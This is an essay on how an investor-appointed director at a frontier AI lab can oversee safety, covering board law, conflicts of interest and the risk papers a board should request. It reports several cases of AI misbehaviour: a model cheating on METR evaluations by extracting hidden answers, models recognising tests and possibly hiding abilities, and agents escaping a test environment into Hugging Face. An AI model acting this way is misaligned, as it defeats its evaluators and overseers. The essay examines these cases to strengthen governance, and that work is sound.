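# How an investor's director at an AI lab can oversee safety

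## What powers and duties does an investor's director have at an AI lab?

A small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Those relevant here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he merged into his rocket maker SpaceX in 2026. Building these models is very expensive, and some of the investors who fund it get a say in how the company runs, sometimes through an investor director, a voting board member whom an investor named or who works for one. The clearest current example is Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, who joined Anthropic's board in May 2023 when Spark led a $450 million funding round, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $450M from Spark, Google, Salesforce* (2023).

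Like other directors, those at AI labs worry about fraud, lawsuits and bad acquisitions, but they also answer for products that the labs themselves warn could cause a catastrophe. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has warned its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. How much one director can do about such a risk depends first on how a board works.

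Shareholders own a company, and managers run it under the board's oversight. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter, the company's founding document. The directors choose the chief executive, whom they can also dismiss, and approve the company's biggest commitments. They act as a body, so a single director cannot order an engineer to stop a training run. She can ask questions, propose agenda items, vote, and have her dissent recorded in the minutes, but the other directors can outvote her.

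An investor can influence a lab in four ways, which people often fail to distinguish when they talk about "having a seat." A board vote lets the investor's director take part in choosing the chief executive and approving large decisions. Access to information is useful even without a vote, because someone who has read the board papers can raise an alarm that an outsider would not know to raise. A protective provision is a term in a contract or charter that bars the company from taking a listed action, such as selling itself, without certain investors' consent, even if the whole board supports the action. Finally, an investor who controls money that the company will soon need can withhold it.

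Microsoft had influence at OpenAI in November 2023 even though it had no director there. It has put more than $13 billion into the company since 2019, according to The Decoder, but it learned that the board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, only just before the public did. It could still offer money, computing power and jobs. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to go. Within five days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

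An investor's money gives it less leverage over a lab that already has plenty. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A single fund could not have put much pressure on it by threatening to sit out the next round. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It will probably need outside money again, but from the stock and debt markets, where no single investor or lender has much influence.

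### The board observer

A board observer may attend meetings and read the board's papers but has no vote. Microsoft took this role at OpenAI after Altman's return (Laird, 2023, *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*; Editorji, *OpenAI's new board takes over, Microsoft to have observer role*). It gave up the role in July 2024, saying that the new board had made good progress. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain were looking into its ties with OpenAI at the time, which may have been the larger reason. OpenAI then stopped giving investors observer seats and offered its main backers regular briefings.

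An observer cannot vote and also has different legal rights and obligations from a director. Both come from a contract, and the obligations usually amount to keeping confidences. The directors can send an observer out of the room, and commonly do so when the company's lawyers give advice. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a US federal appeals court held that two observers did not share directors' liability for a misleading share prospectus, because they could not vote, shareholders could not remove them, and their loyalty was to the firm that had placed them.

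A board observer has fewer duties than a director but also fewer powers. An observer who reads that a dangerous-capability test went badly can tell the investor, as far as the contract allows, and has no duty to do more. A director who reads the same thing has a legal duty to attend to it, and also has a right to company records that an observer lacks. An investor that wants to oversee safety, rather than just monitor its money, should therefore prefer a board seat to an observer role, even where the director's vote will rarely decide anything.

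### Who can name and remove the directors

Only one of the five companies has a director who holds the seat because a financial investor negotiated for it. The table is current as of December 2026, except that the details for Alphabet and Meta, whose boards change slowly, date from 2025.

| Company | Listed on a stock exchange | Who controls elections to the board | Directors with investor ties |
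|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | No | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat | None named by an investor |
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats, the founders for three | Yasmin Razavi (Spark Capital) |
| Google (Alphabet) | Yes, since 2004 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | John Doerr and Ram Shriram, early backers |
| Meta | Yes, since 2012 | Mark Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths of the votes | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist |
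| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes, since June 2026 | Elon Musk, through shares with ten votes each | Antonio Gracias of Valor Equity Partners, before the listing |

No investor can appoint a director at OpenAI. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group after the October 2025 restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation's 26%, but its shares give it no say over who sits on the board. The newest directors are David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the custody bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reads their appointment in July as preparation for a stock listing, possibly in 2027.

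Anthropic lists seven board members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects four of them. That majority is recent, since Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, joined in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined in April.

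The two Amodeis and Razavi hold the other three seats. The seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote for these seats, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors' contractual rights to a seat usually lapse when a company lists. Unless Spark kept such a right, Razavi now stays on the board only as long as the founders want her there.

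Her vote is also limited, because on a board of seven it decides a question only when the other six directors split evenly. That requires at least one of the Trust's four directors to side with the Amodeis, or the Amodeis to disagree with each other. This could well happen over a contested release, but she would still have few chances to cast the deciding vote, and Anthropic seems to have wanted it that way. No venture firm owns more than 2% of the company, and Anthropic told investors it wanted to keep each firm below that level so that none gained outsized control, according to a source in Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table*. HotNews.ro's *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi*, drawing on profiles in the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*, reports that Razavi is the only financial investor ever to receive a seat.

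Amazon and Google, the largest outside shareholders, have less of a formal voice than she does. Each holds Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion, but both receive a class of share without ordinary voting rights, according to the company's listing documents as described in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator thezvi. US competition law would also make it hard for a Google executive to sit on Anthropic's board, because the two companies compete. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic the computing power it runs on, under contracts worth roughly $110 billion each, so they can use that commercial relationship to influence it instead.

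Founder control goes further at SpaceX. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chair of a nine-member board, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that under the draft prospectus only holders of the shares with ten votes each can remove him, so in effect only he can. Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that the provision "is not common". He said the board normally keeps the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and founders with voting control get their way by replacing the board.

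Stock exchanges also require less of such companies. Nasdaq doesn't require a majority of independent directors at a "controlled company", where one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. SpaceX told investors that it would rely on this exemption and that only its audit committee had to be independent, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026). Meta is also a controlled company. Most of its directors are independent, but if every other director voted to delay a model, Zuckerberg could still elect a different board.

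So an investor's director at Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX can only get information, argue and put objections on record. At Anthropic, the director also occasionally has the deciding vote. None of the five founders or controlling bodies needs the support of an investor's director to pass a decision. Every director has the same legal duties, however weak the seat, and those duties give the director standing to insist on answers.

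### What the director owes, and to whom

An investor's director owes her fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders as a whole, not to the investor that put her forward. Most of the law described below is Delaware's, because OpenAI Group, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware companies. SpaceX is a Texas company, and in 2025 Texas legislators made it harder to sue directors of listed companies by requiring shareholders to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of law or an act outside the company's powers.

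The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts reasonably available before they vote. Courts hold them liable only for gross negligence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had been grossly negligent when they approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting without any written valuation. The decision alarmed boards so much that the next year the legislature let companies put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. Most large companies adopted one, so directors still owe the duty but seldom pay damages for breaching it.

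The duty of loyalty requires a director to put the company's interests before her own and to act in good faith, which means she cannot knowingly ignore her responsibilities. No charter clause can remove her liability for breaching this duty.

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit written into the charter and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity, and it warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities on that account. A court will uphold the directors' balancing if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment could have approved the result. In practice this permits a good deal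 and commands very little. A director who votes to delay a profitable model can defend the vote, and so, usually, can a colleague who votes to ship it. (At OpenAI Group, Delaware's attorney general has tilted the scale: on safety and security questions the directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.)

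Few people can enforce the balancing duty. Those affected by the company's conduct cannot sue over it, and shareholders of an unlisted company must together hold at least 2% of its shares to do so. According to Newcomer's figures, no venture firm holds more than 2% of Anthropic. Shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million worth of shares, which is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83. The November listing therefore gave thousands of people standing to bring a claim that hardly anyone could have brought alone a month earlier, though winning one remains difficult.

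### The duty of oversight

Most of what could go wrong at a lab would never reach the board for a decision. Managers would run the training, read the test results and handle any leak, and the directors would find out afterwards or not at all. The duty of oversight covers these problems. Courts and lawyers call it Caremark, after the 1996 case that set it out. Employees of Caremark International, a health-care company, had paid doctors to refer patients. The company pleaded guilty to a federal crime and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for having missed the misconduct. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he wrote that a board must make a good-faith attempt to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system adequate to bring such problems to its attention.

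The Delaware Supreme Court put the test into its present form in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so cut themselves off from learning of problems that needed their attention. In either case, the shareholder has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, which here means they knew they were not doing their job. Having a poor system or missing a warning sign isn't enough to make them liable.

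Courts set the bar there partly because charter clauses excuse carelessness, leaving only disloyalty to sue over. Judges also defend it on the merits, because warning signs look obvious after a disaster and a court that judged with hindsight would punish boards for bad luck. Allen added that a demanding test serves shareholders, since capable people would otherwise refuse to serve as directors.

For two decades, courts dismissed almost every such claim at the outset. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) improved the chances of bringing one successfully. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it had made and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Shareholders inspected the board's records and then sued. They alleged that no board committee dealt with food safety, that the directors had no regular time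 for discussing it, and that managers had no standing instruction to report on it. They also alleged that inspectors had found problems for years and managers had known, but that the minutes contained no sign that the board had been told. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The directors themselves must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting to the board on any risk as central to the business as food safety is to an ice-cream maker.

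Two years later a judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers reported on safety only when they chose to, and that the board had no process for receiving employees' safety complaints. They also alleged that after the first crash the board treated it mainly as a publicity problem and did not ask whether the aircraft should keep flying. Zurn let the claim proceed on both parts of the test, because the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash and that it consciously ignored the crash as a warning. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

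In both cases the courts were deciding whether a lawsuit could go ahead, so they assumed the shareholders' account was true. Neither case ended in a finding that a director had acted in bad faith. But the decisions are fairly specific about what the boards allegedly lacked, and the list largely applies to an AI lab too: a named group of directors responsible for the risk, regularly scheduled time to discuss it, instructions to managers about what they must report, and a way for staff to report to the board. Anyone with access to the board's minutes could check for all four in an afternoon.

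How far the duty reaches at an AI lab is less certain. Both Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety regulation, and judges have been reluctant to extend oversight liability to dangers that no law covers. In 2022 Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company through which hackers had reached thousands of customers, including US government agencies. He accepted that cybersecurity was central to the company and that the full board had not discussed it for more than two years, but he held that this was not bad faith. The company had not broken any law on cybersecurity. AI labs fall somewhere between these cases. Since January 2026 a California statute, SB 53, has required the largest developers to report critical incidents and to publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and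 the safeguards each level requires. A board that never asked whether its company was following the framework would look much more like Blue Bell's board.

### Two loyalties

An investor's director usually has a second job with its own duties. A partner in a venture firm, for example, owes loyalty to the fund and the people whose money it manages. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a person who sits on two boards owes each of them the full duty, and that there is no safe harbour for divided loyalty. Two directors of the chemical company UOP were also directors of its majority owner, Signal. They used UOP's information to work out for Signal that buying the remaining shares would be a good investment at any price up to $24 a share. They did not show this study to UOP's other directors, who agreed to $21.

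A court applied the same rule to directors from venture funds in the *Trados* litigation (2013). They had approved the sale of a software company for $60 million, of which the funds' preferred shares took $52.2 million and the ordinary shareholders got nothing. The judge found that the funds' interest in an exit had influenced their decision. The directors escaped liability because the ordinary shares were already worth nothing before the sale.

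At an AI lab, the conflict is likely to be over timing. Spark put $777 million into Anthropic and stood to make about twelve times that, according to Private Equity International's *Spark Capital poised to see about 12x return on $777m Anthropic bet*. HotNews.ro, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the stake at around $11 billion after the listing. That is somewhat under 1% of the company. Holders of more than 0.5% cannot sell some or all of their shares for up to a year, so the fund is exposed to changes in the price during that time. A catastrophe would hurt the fund badly, but so would a three-month delay, which is far more likely. The fund also can't lose more than it put in, while people harmed by a catastrophe can lose everything. Nothing suggests that Razavi has voted with the fund's interest in mind, but anyone in her place would have an incentive to do so.

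Directors whom investors didn't appoint can also have a financial stake that might affect their judgment. Narasimhan, whom the Trust appointed, bought about $10 million of Anthropic shares through a company that he and his wife own, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Under Delaware's statute, owning shares does not by itself give a director of a public benefit corporation a conflict of interest when she weighs profit against the public benefit.

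A director's two loyalties conflict most often over confidential information. Delaware judges have accepted that a director whom everyone understands to represent an investor may generally share what she learns with that investor, as Vice Chancellor Travis Laster wrote in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). But the investor may not use the information against the company, as Signal did, and the company can agree stricter terms with the fund. Since Anthropic listed, securities law also applies. If a director told her fund that an unreleased model had failed a safety test, and this was likely to move the share price, the fund could not trade until the news was public. Some of what a lab's board hears, such as how a model helps with a weapon or where the lab's security is weak, should stay within the board even when the law allows sharing it, because a fund's email is easier to break into than a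 lab's.

A director can deal with most of this in writing before her first meeting. A short letter, countersigned by the company's general counsel, would name the people at the fund who may receive board information, list the subjects she will not pass on to anyone, and commit the fund to stop trading when she tells it to. She would also keep a register of the fund's stakes in the lab's competitors, suppliers and large customers. Razavi, for instance, has also invested in MatX, which makes AI chips. If Anthropic ever considered buying from MatX, she would declare the interest and leave the room for that item. An outsider could then ask whether the letter and the register exist and when the director last updated them. Listed companies also have to publish significant dealings with their directors, so the outsider could check part of the answer.

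### Avoiding liability and being diligent

A director can meet all the duties above and still know almost nothing about the models. The SolarWinds directors won their case, and a lab's board could set up a committee, hear a reassuring half-hour report from management each quarter, and ask no questions without being held liable in Delaware. Courts ask whether directors knowingly failed to do their job, but when the risk is mass death, what matters is whether they did it well.

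Ordinary negligence law comes closer. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* times its size *L*, or *B* < *PL*. When the precaution is asking a question, *P* has to include the chance that the answer changes what the company does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question takes ten hours of staff time and has a one in a thousand chance of exposing a flaw that would otherwise kill a thousand people, and that the board would act on the answer one time in ten. Asking it then saves a tenth of a life on average, or one life per hundred hours of work, which is more good than almost any other use of those hours would do.

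The moral case for asking about dangers does not depend on the arithmetic. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, unaware of a danger he would have known about had he read his medical journal. Smith called the failure to read a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant, and asked how far the blame for it extends to the harm that person later does unknowingly. Most people find it natural to think that the doctor's ignorance does not excuse him, because it was his job to know and he could easily have found out. A director who could have learned of a grave danger by asking for one document is in the same position as the doctor.

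Some philosophers disagree. Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that ignorance excuses unless it stems from an earlier occasion when the person knowingly did wrong, and such occasions may be rare. The doctor, for example, may honestly have thought he was up to date. Even if Rosen is right in general, his argument does little to excuse a director. She accepted a post whose main duty is to keep herself informed, at a company that publicly describes its product as possibly catastrophic. If she then doesn't ask questions, it is hard to see how she could have failed to realise that she should.

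The more practical reply is that directors have to be free to rely on managers. A board may meet eight times a year. Its members cannot rerun the tests, and most could not interpret the raw results. If a director treats every report as suspect, managers will soon tell her less. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and experts. Without that protection, nobody could run a sizable company.

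A director can rely on a manager's report only if she has received one, has some reason to think its author knows the subject, and has seen nothing that should make her doubt it. If the shareholders' account was accurate, Blue Bell's directors had no report on listeria to rely on. Their managers had the findings, and the board could have obtained them by asking.

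## What should the director ask to see about a model's risks?

A director needs a written risk paper from management before a large training run, before internal deployment (when the lab's own staff start using the model for real work), before public release, and after an incident. From training to internal use to release, the model reaches more people and systems, and each step is harder to undo than the last. An incident suggests that an earlier paper was wrong about something.

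Labs divide the process in much the same way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. The company is vaguer about the board's role, writing that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's directors "may" oversee these decisions. A director would want the company to change "may" to "will".

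The full evidence for one decision could easily fill hundreds of pages, as Anthropic noted in 2024, and no director will read it all. She should ask for a summary of about ten pages, signed by one named manager and delivered a week before the meeting. She should also ask for the right to open any document it relies on.

### What goes into a risk paper

The paper should start with threat scenarios, which are short accounts of how the model could lead to mass harm. Each should cover who acts, what the model contributes, what else they would need, and how many people they could hurt. It should be specific enough to test, such as "A biology graduate uses the model to grow and spread a known pathogen", rather than a heading like "Biological risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers four categories: cyberattacks; chemical,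 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework counts a risk as severe if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

Managers should also list the dangers they left out and explain why. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the main document that sets safety levels for its models. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought the company might now deal with persuasion through its usage rules or treat it as a matter for regulators. Dropping it may be reasonable, but the board should know about the choice.

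The director should next ask for a table of evaluation results, with a row for each capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the lab's framework requires stronger safeguards. Each row should give the test, the score that would signal a crossing, the date staff chose that score, and the model's result. The date is needed because people who have already seen a result are tempted to change the score that counts as a crossing. Each row should end in one of three verdicts: crossed, ruled out, or can't tell. OpenAI says that some tests can help rule out a crossing, but that a high score on them does not prove one. It also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, and a director should expect this by default.

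A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. Testers draw out a model's abilities through elicitation, which means giving it tools, better instructions, more attempts or extra training. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time effort as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. So the paper should state how many expert-days the testers spent, whether scores were still rising when they stopped, and whether they had a version of the model without its usual refusals. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, received a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one (METR, 2026). METR also found that the model reasoned a good deal about its test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do, so managers should report any signs of this.

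For each safeguard, the director needs to know what share of the model's activity it covers, when someone last tried to defeat it, and whether they succeeded. Coverage is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed in August that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. A director who had asked in the spring only whether monitoring was in place could have received a truthful yes without learning of this gap. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring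 takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. On security, managers should tell the director the most capable attacker they think they could stop from stealing the model, and how many employees could copy it.

Managers should then estimate the remaining risk for each scenario as a range and explain why they cannot narrow it. Anthropic's goal for such arguments was a conclusion that others can check, ideally an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Any such number is a guess, as many engineers will object, but "low" is also a guess, and two people who both call a risk "low" may differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates. A board can easily reveal such differences by having three experts write down their estimates separately and printing all three.

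The paper should include the views of staff who disagree, in their own words. If nobody disagrees, it should list the people the author asked. The paper should end with the findings that would reverse the recommendation and name who is watching for each. OpenAI commits to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A useful entry might be "if outside testers get past the biology filter in under 20 hours, we withdraw access".

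### How the paper changes at each moment

Before a training run, there is no model to test, so managers have to forecast. In their paper, they should list the abilities they expect the new model to have, based on the previous model and smaller runs, and the thresholds it might cross during training. They should also specify when staff will pause to test saved copies and who can halt the run. The most relevant scenarios are theft and the model's own misbehaviour, since customers can't use it yet.

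OpenAI's leaders have suggested basing common thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Staff can track perplexity while a model trains. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A forecast based on perplexity alone could therefore be badly wrong about dangerous abilities.

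Before the lab deploys a model internally, the director should see which staff will use it, which systems it can reach, and what it may do without a person's approval. She should also ask for a small trial before wider use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a trial with a model built for long tasks. Limited use by employees exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited access. The board should expect similar surprises, and the board paper should set a date for managers to report the trial's findings.

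The paper prepared before a release needs the most detail, because many outsiders will attack the safeguards. Staff must confirm that they tested the version they plan to ship, and list anything they changed afterwards. The company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so if it plans to allow downloads, its estimate of the remaining risk has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Managers should also compare release with realistic alternatives, such as waiting a month or giving access only to selected customers.

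After an incident, the board needs two papers. The first is a short paper within a day or two that covers what staff know, whether they have contained the problem, whether the same weakness exists elsewhere, and whom they have told. The second is a fuller paper after the investigation that compares the earlier risk papers with what happened. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a director could have asked who had vouched for that environment and on what evidence.

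### What labs already write

Many of these items appear in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity with a model is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI labs did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to show why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

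Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, largely because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A lab that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

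OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI has rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for cyberattacks. These levels describe what a model can do, so a director who knows only the level doesn't know how much risk remains after the safeguards.

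Anthropic's risk reports are closer to a board paper. The company introduced them in February 2026 with version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. They combine threat scenarios, abilities and safeguards into an overall judgment of the risk. But Anthropic writes them periodically and for the public, while a board needs a version for each decision that includes whatever the company considers too sensitive to publish.

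In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that AI's unpredictability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the proposed process. A team member who didn't write the case writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The company's safety committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

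The proposal therefore covers dissent, safeguards and the findings that would stop a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that it applies only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI's November account extends safety reviews to those stages. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give the board and technical staff a veto, because the three people who now hold one are all senior managers. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. A director can ask for blocked attempts to be counted straight away, because they warn the lab before harm is done.

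### How the published frameworks score

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One or two researchers made the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, including governance, which covers who decides, who checks, and what the board and the public learn.

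| Framework | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

The gap between the typical company and the combined best is widest in governance, so a director can often ask for something that another lab has already promised. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, a team independent of management that tests whether controls work. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so it is hard for a director to tell from the published text how much remaining risk would be too much. She should ask the board to set that level itself.

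The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a lab may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a safety document, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which came third. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and it penalises flexible wording that may be sensible while the science is still developing. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. They are more useful for finding missing promises than for ranking the companies by safety.

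### What California requires

The director should ask for a copy of everything the company sends to the state under SB 53. These documents already exist, so sharing them adds little work. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under the framework, along with the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

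*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken this law at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out three risk tiers for three of its four categories and none for the fourth, harmful manipulation. Forlini found no tiers in the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

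OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how OpenAI's practices fit legal requirements. It had described the two documents in much the same way in May (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's wording supports arguments on both sides. The company commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which does not plainly promise to publish a tier for each model. But it also writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, and the law requires a public summary of assessments made under the framework. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Without waiting for a court, a director could ask for the loss-of-control assessment of Astra and check whether it was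 finished before the release.

### When one number misleads

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a headline figure can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time it takes people, that the model completes half the time. It gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated in the same set-up. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

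| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

A director who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would think Sol was about level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, while one who saw only the 270-hour figure would think it could do almost seven weeks of full-time work. Neither figure is reliable on its own. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR does not consider any of the figures robust.

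METR put the time horizon of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A board could still use an estimate with a range this wide.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. A board paper should state this basis, because a reader could easily assume that the conclusion came from the time horizon. The paper should also report the cheating as a separate finding. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such behaviour, but warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to hide it better.

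A clean test result can also mislead. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate per run is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a 1% rate would produce about 300 failures if staff and customers then ran the model 30,000 times. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

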